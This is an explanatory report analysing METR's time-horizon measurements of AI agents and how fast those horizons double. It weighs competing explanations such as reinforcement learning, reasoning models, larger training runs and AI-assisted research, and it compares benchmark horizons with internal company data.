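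This is because METR's straight-line fit uses a model's results on all the tasks, most of which lie outside the flat stretch. The fit cannot follow the flat stretch, so its estimate of the task length, in human time, at which such a model succeeds 50% of the time is off. But the estimates still rank and space the models roughly by ability. With an R² of 0.996, the two scales typically differ by about a quarter of a doubling. The rise from GPT-4o to o1 was 2.7 doublings, so most of it must reflect a real gain in ability.

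The conclusion that going from 3 to 30 minutes is easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours therefore applies most clearly to the corrected horizons. On METR's published scale, multiplying the horizon by a given factor is closer to a fixed gain in ability than the flat stretch alone would suggest. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or quickly with length among tasks longer than those in the suite. This would change the measured doubling time even if ability kept improving at the same rate.

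### Uncertainty in the human times

All these tests assume that the time each task takes a human is known. ErnestScribbler dropped this assumption in a reanalysis on November 29, 2026. The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

A change of that size would not remove the difference between the recent and long-run rates. It would raise METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 131 days to at most about 144, still below the 196 days since 2019.

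No one has tested whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled. If they were, recent models' horizons are underestimated, and the true trend is steeper than measured. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, horizons on the enlarged suite doubled every 156 days on average. If a typical professional would need 1.5 times as long as the people timed on tasks near Opus 4.5's horizon, but the same time on tasks near GPT-4's, the doubling time would be 143 days.

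This bias would make the acceleration look smaller than it is. METR suspects an error in the opposite direction in its longest tasks, whose estimated times may be too long.

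## Explanations for the faster pace

Researchers mostly explain the faster growth in time horizons by new training methods, larger training runs, or AI's own help with AI research. Growth should slow if it came from a training method whose easy gains run out, but it should keep speeding up if better models help build even better ones. These causes may have acted at different times, since horizons began to grow faster in 2024 and growth for Anthropic's models may have sped up again since late 2025.

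### Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks

Kwa and colleagues use "agency training" to mean reinforcement learning on tasks that take a long sequence of actions, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what goes wrong.

Agency training could lengthen horizons by teaching models to notice and repair their mistakes, since a long task gives a model many chances to fail. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps, its chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n, which falls to 50% at 69 steps. If it learns to repair half of these mistakes, it can complete 138 steps half the time. If it repairs nine out of ten, it can complete 693. In real tasks, the risk varies more than this. A constant risk per step would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR usually finds it to be a quarter to a sixth.

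Kwa and colleagues found signs of better recovery from mistakes when they read a random sample of failed runs by two models:

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

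GPT-4 often got stuck repeating an action that had just failed, and o1 rarely did. Other types of failure are harder to compare because the tasks o1 failed were harder. The transcripts don't show which part of training caused the differences between the two models.

If reinforcement learning drove the gains, they should be smaller on tasks where a computer cannot check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. But lower performance does not imply slower improvement, and models improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks in METR's original suite.

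Agency training can raise the growth rate for years if developers keep producing longer and harder training tasks and models keep learning from them. If training mostly removes a few common faults, it gives a single boost, and the gains stop once those faults are gone. Repeated failed actions accounted for only 2 of o1's 32 failures, so reducing that fault further would have gained little.

### When reinforcement learning becomes a large share of compute

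The LessWrong post that put growth at about tenfold a year gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly because they started from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of all training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. The author therefore expected horizon growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

For example, suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning starts with a sixteenth of it. If the compute for reinforcement learning grows 16-fold a year, it makes up a quarter of the total after one year and all of it after two. From then on it can grow only fourfold a year, so each doubling takes twice as long. If each doubling of this compute lengthens horizons by the same factor, a horizon doubling time of 3.5 months would become seven months. In practice the slowdown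 would start earlier, since developers also need compute for other stages of training.

Even a temporary boost would have a lasting effect on time horizons. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would add 3.4 doublings, making horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. That gain equals two years of progress at the old rate. The post's author points out that developers got this progress at almost no extra cost, because total compute did not have to grow any faster than before.

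The expected slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. If horizons had returned to a seven-month doubling right after Claude Opus 4.5, the record would have been about 8 hours when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April. METR measured at least 16 hours for an early version of that model. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5 months in the post.

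This is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but the post also allowed for one in 2027. Developers publish little about how they divide their compute, so it is hard to tell whether the condition for a slowdown has been met. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that reinforcement learning's share of compute is now very high and may be impossible to double again. If that is right, the slowdown should come soon, unless something else is now driving growth.

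### Reasoning models and the speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, but horizons had already been growing quickly since GPT-4o in May, which complicates this explanation. The following table compares models with and without reasoning training. The doubling times are new calculations from METR's horizons, each based on only two models.

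| First and last model | Reasoning models? | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | No | 554 days | 728 days |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | No | 98 days | 93 days |
| o1-preview to GPT-5 (August 2025) | Yes | 125 days | 94 days |

Between May and October 2024, models without reasoning training improved at least as fast as OpenAI's reasoning models did over the following year. Much of this improvement was probably catch-up after the stall that followed GPT-4. Over the whole period from March 2023 to October 2024, these models' horizons doubled every 242 days on the original suite and every 253 days on the enlarged one, slower than the long-run average. Reasoning models kept up the fast rate for much longer.

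Reasoning models may have caused the faster pace even though Epoch AI dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, with a 90% interval that ends before o1-preview came out. That date comes from fitting a broken line whose two parts have to meet, so a sudden jump followed by a steeper slope can look like a break several months earlier. In Epoch AI's later fit with separate lines, reasoning models started 4.7 points above the other models in mid-September 2024 and gained about 8 points more per year. Extended backward, the two lines meet 4.7 / 8 = 0.59 years earlier, in mid-February 2024.

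The comparison also cannot separate the effects of reasoning from those of training on agentic tasks. A developer can use reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks without teaching a model to reason at length before it answers, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 may have improved partly for the same reason.

### Larger training runs

Training compute has grown throughout the period, so it can explain a faster pace only if it began to grow faster or if developers used it better. Developers did have more money to spend on compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026.

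Mythos Preview is the model most often associated with a large training run. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic used around 10^27 arithmetic operations to train it. According to the analysis, this is roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute, so compute alone would not make the model an outlier. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, but said it could not publish the details needed to check this.

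METR later had access to Anthropic's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's recent acceleration. dprkay suggests that this may apply only to the slope of the trend. A company whose compute grows steadily can still limit the compute it uses on several models and then use much more on one, which would produce a jump in time horizon.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

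The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

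The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results:

| Models and method | Growth since October 2025 relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
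| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The earlier period in this comparison starts in March 2024, so it mostly covers a time when horizons were already growing quickly. METR's result would therefore be a second acceleration, after the one in 2024. On METR's original suite, the horizons of Anthropic's models doubled about every 136 days from Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). If AECI keeps rising in step with the logarithm of time horizon, as it did for earlier models, growing 1.9 times as fast would mean doubling roughly every 72 days. METR's estimate for public models is much slower,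 at 3.6 months, which is a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

Mythos Preview again raises the question of whether there was a jump or a change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but that the scores of its unreleased models rule this out. dprkay refitted the same graph with both a jump and a new slope, and found that the slope after the jump was still 1.63 times as steep as before. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give the model time to affect research, gave a ratio of 1.69. Both figures are within METR's interval but below its central estimate. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently.

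The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, and 80% refers to the extra progress, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Hiring is one possible reason. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention it as a major factor.

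Readers cannot check this attribution because the terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was removed, and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also warned that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer or language model can grade, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press).

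### How much AI would have to help

Doubling the pace of progress would require AI to speed up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the required speed-up in three steps:

1. Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If each had supplied half of the growth, algorithmic progress would have to triple (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
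2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labor × compute). With the same compute, doubling progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up has reached about ten times.

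Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to this estimate. Both figures are uncertain. Cotra works backward from a doubled pace, so the estimate cannot be used to confirm that AI caused the doubling. If the true acceleration were 1.4 times, as in METR's comparison with all developers, the same equal-shares model would require only 3.2 times as much labor, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

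Estimates from earlier in 2026 were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up of research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic shortly before the Mythos announcement. Even if all research work had sped up 1.6 times, capabilities would progress only about 13% faster under Cotra's model. AI's help can therefore explain little of Mythos Preview's advance, which is consistent with Anthropic's account.

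By the second quarter, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR nevertheless concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. The result depends on how much of research is coding. Eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8, if coding counts as much as everything else combined, but only doubles it if coding counts for a third.

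If AI is now the main cause, growth could keep accelerating. Cotra expects each generation of models to speed up work on the next, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. If the compute argument is right, growth should instead slow in 2027, returning toward a seven-month doubling.

### What release dates can separate

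Release dates can rule out causes that came too late. The longest horizon METR measured for any model released in 2024 was 39 minutes, so AI agents could not have done much of the research behind that year's speed-up. Reasoning models came too late to explain the growth between May and August 2024, though they can explain why fast growth continued. Agency training has no clear starting date, so release dates cannot separate its effect from the effect of reasoning.

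A new model takes time to affect later models. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, and dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) take three to six months longer than other improvements to show up in new models. If so, Mythos Preview's help would appear mainly in models from the summer onward, too late to explain the faster progress that METR dates from October 2025. Earlier models or other causes must have started it. Later releases offer a better test of AI's contribution, if Anthropic also publishes how much compute it used to train them.

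## November 2026: a 3.6-month doubling on harder tasks

METR's update of November 20, 2026 puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow about tenfold a year. Kinniment and colleagues also introduced a set of harder tasks (TH2), on which public models reach 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about one hour.

### What longer tasks add

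METR needed harder tasks because it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its enlarged suite (TH1.1). According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

A horizon estimate depends less on the slope of the fitted curve (β) when the test includes longer tasks. A model that succeeds on 75% of two-hour tasks has a horizon of 8 hours if β is 0.8 and 31 hours if β is 0.4. If METR also tests the model on 20-hour tasks and it succeeds on 55% of them, the same slopes give horizons of 26 and 33 hours.

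Adding longer tasks does not remove errors in the human times, which are hardest to measure for the longest tasks. An error common to all tasks would barely affect the pace, but an error in only the new tasks would change just the recent end of the trend. For example, if the TH2 times were all 50% too long, the longest horizon would be 18 hours instead of 27.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking how success rates vary with human time whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks, since another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes would distort the measured pace.

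METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. In an optimization task, an agent tries to improve a score, such as the speed of a program, and there is no single correct answer. Once a model beats everyone who tried, nobody knows how long a person would need to match it, so METR can't use the task to measure a time horizon. It can still use the task to check whether a newer model is better.

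In observations from September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this judgment mainly on an optimization task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. This is evidence of continued progress, but it does not measure how fast that progress is.

### Whether the pace increased again

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. METR's January estimate for models since 2023 was 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, so the new figure lies just inside the old interval.

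Starting the fit later also gives nearly the same doubling time without any of the new tasks. TH1.1 horizons doubled every 111 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to the early version of Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026), compared with every 123 days when the fit starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. The November figure therefore supports the fast pace of 2025 and early 2026 but is not evidence of another acceleration after that.

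### From 5 hours 20 minutes to 27 hours

The longest horizon itself has grown more slowly than the 3.6-month figure suggests. Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1. Reaching 27 hours takes 2.3 doublings. If the 27-hour model came out on the day of METR's update, 361 days after Opus 4.5, the doubling time is

361 / log₂(27 / 5.33) = 154 days, or 5.1 months.

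The calculations in this section are new, not METR's. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model released on November 20 would have had a horizon of about 52 hours, almost twice the reported maximum. The difference could come from the release date, the choice of starting point or the change of tasks.

An earlier release date shortens the doubling time because the same growth took fewer days. The table shows the effect for four starting models, using their TH1.1 horizons and two possible release dates for the 27-hour model:

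| Starting model | Horizon | Doublings up to 27 hours | Released September 1, 2026 | Released November 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 4.8 | 117 days | 133 days |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 2.9 | 134 days | 161 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2.3 | 120 days | 154 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1.2 | 178 days | 246 days |

If the model came out in early August, growth since Opus 4.5 matches the 3.6-month rate exactly.

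Opus 4.6 is a poor starting point for the last row because its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons could have more than quintupled since then or not grown at all. If the release was in November, the row's doubling time of 246 days seems to show growth slower than the old seven-month pace, but it falls to 170 days with the shared-slope estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6.

A fitted line uses all the models instead of two, so it is less sensitive to the release date. The next table adds a 27-hour model to the TH1.1 horizons of the earlier models:

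| Release date of the 27-hour model | Fit since March 2023 | Fit since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not included | 123 days | 111 days |
| June 1, 2026 | 119 days | 106 days |
| September 1, 2026 | 122 days | 118 days |
| November 20, 2026 | 126 days | 133 days |

The doubling time since 2023 stays close to four months whatever release date is assumed for the 27-hour model. The doubling time since 2025 varies from 3.5 to 4.4 months because that fit has only eight models, and the first and last have almost half of the total leverage (0.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.49 for the 27-hour model, out of 2, assuming a September release). If the TH2 times were 1.5 times too long, correcting them would lengthen the doubling time since 2025 from 118 to 130 days.

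These comparisons also mix two sets of tasks. If a model that scores 27 hours on TH2 would have scored 52 hours on TH1.1, or 1.9 times as long, the change of tasks would explain the whole gap between the 3.6-month rate and the growth since Opus 4.5. A difference of that size would not be unusual. When METR switched to TH1.1, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by a factor of 1.6, and its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by about half.

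A suite with more long tasks may also produce shorter horizons. In March, METR tried several reasonable changes to its analysis, and most of them lowered the newest models' 50% horizons on TH1.1. Using other success curves lowered them by up to 35%. If better data near the 50% point have the same effect, TH1.1 overstated the horizons of early 2026, and comparing them with TH2 results makes later growth look slower than it was.

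The results for Opus 4.5 and the 27-hour model alone are not enough to rule out the old seven-month doubling time. At that pace, Opus 4.5's horizon would have grown to about 17 hours by November 20, within a factor of two of the 27 hours METR found. Over the longer period since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same pace would have produced a horizon of only about 8 hours, less than a third of what METR found.

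The 27-hour result is also close to the 24 hours that Ajeya Cotra forecast in January for the end of 2026. In March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that this forecast was much too low. Of the trends Cotra compared, doubling every seven months implies about 14 hours by November 20, and doubling every four months implies about 34. The result is below the four-month projection but much closer to it than to the seven-month one.

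### Tasks that are hard to score

The 3.6-month figure does not cover work that depends on judgment. METR tested such work separately, using tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

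Models are improving on these tasks too. A year ago, METR rated the models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates those of newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". But two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart they are or how close the next level is. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

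METR's evidence therefore does not show whether progress on such tasks is as fast as on tasks with checkable answers. Company data on employees' everyday use of agents cover a wider range of work, and one critic takes them as evidence that progress on that work is much slower.

### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overstate both what AI can do in real work and how fast it is improving. Naam compares these extrapolations with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for September 1, 2026 is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly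 from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

The OpenAI data come from the company's November 18 report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how its researchers spend their time, how much they use coding agents, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. The result closest to a time horizon is the agents' success rate on research tasks that employees give them. Agents complete 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

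Success also depends strongly on the kind of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

Naam's claim about growth concerns OpenAI. Naam's source for Google is the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which describes only one model, so it can show how far real work lags behind a benchmark but not how fast the horizon is growing.

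### How large the gap is

The 133-fold gap is between OpenAI's 12 minutes and 26.7 hours, an 80% horizon extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than measured by METR. METR's own maximum in November was about 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate. Since 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, that corresponds to roughly 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

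Naam's own comparison, which covers the same models instead of the frontier, gives similar ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

The gap is smaller still at a 50% success rate. A curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 2.8 hours (the geometric mean of two and four hours) has a β of 0.58 and crosses 50% at about 2 hours 10 minutes. This assumes that both figures describe the same models and tasks.

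| Comparison with OpenAI's internal horizon | Success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier horizon extrapolated from the ECI | 80% | 133 |
| Extrapolated horizon of the same models | 80% | 33 |
| METR's 27 hours, converted to 80% | 80% | 22 to 34 |
| METR's 27 hours | 50% | about 13 |

At METR's pace, a ratio of 133 corresponds to about 25 months of progress and a ratio of 13 to about 13 months.

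Part of the remaining gap may come from whose time is used as the baseline. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, while METR times people who are new to the work. On METR's own code, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same applies at OpenAI, a job that takes one of its researchers two hours could take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, which is enough to account for the 13-fold gap.

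The tasks also differ, since METR's are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while employees' requests are often vague or depend on earlier work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a large gap in horizon length does not contradict its results.

There is other evidence that the gap is real. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. A high ECI score is therefore a poor predictor of how reliably a model does a company's everyday work, which supports Naam's objection to the extrapolations.

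Agents with a low 80% horizon can still occasionally complete much longer tasks. The curve above gives them about a 20% chance on a 24-hour task. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

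### Whether the growth rates are comparable

Naam's point about growth matters more for the doubling time, because a constant gap in level would not change the pace. But June to October is a short period, in which a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of only 2.2. On METR's original tasks, the record grew by a factor of 1.5 in the almost four months from o3 to GPT-5, then more than doubled in the next three and a half months.

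A 2.2-fold increase in the horizon also corresponds to only a small change in the success rates used to estimate it. With a β of 0.58, it would raise success on 12-minute tasks from 80% to 86%. A shift in what employees ask agents to do could easily hide such a gain. If a tenth of all delegated work moved from checking training runs (79% success) to complex inference coding (25%), average success would fall by 5.4 percentage points.

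OpenAI's September report describes a shift of this kind, with the company's agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. METR gives old and new models the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's employees choose new tasks as the models improve. If employees give a better model harder work of the same length, the internal horizon can stay the same while the models' ability grows.

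The choice of tasks can also bias the result upward. Employees learn which requests agents handle well and may stop delegating the others, which would raise success rates even if the models did not improve. The data on delegated tasks do not show which effect is larger, so the models' ability could be growing faster or slower than the internal horizon.

Naam answers the objection that some real tasks are impossible, for example because the idea behind an experiment does not work. Such tasks lower the horizon but have little effect on its growth. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so the 80% horizon is about a third as long when β is 0.6. As long as that share and β stay the same, this shortens every month's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time does not change. If at least 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can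 reach 80%.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of its research. If Anthropic's models are much better at real work, the OpenAI and Google data understate what the best models can do, though this would not explain slow growth within OpenAI.

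The internal data are good evidence that extrapolated horizons do not describe how reliably agents do everyday research, but weak evidence about the doubling time. OpenAI could provide a better test by giving its June and October models the same sample of employees' tasks.
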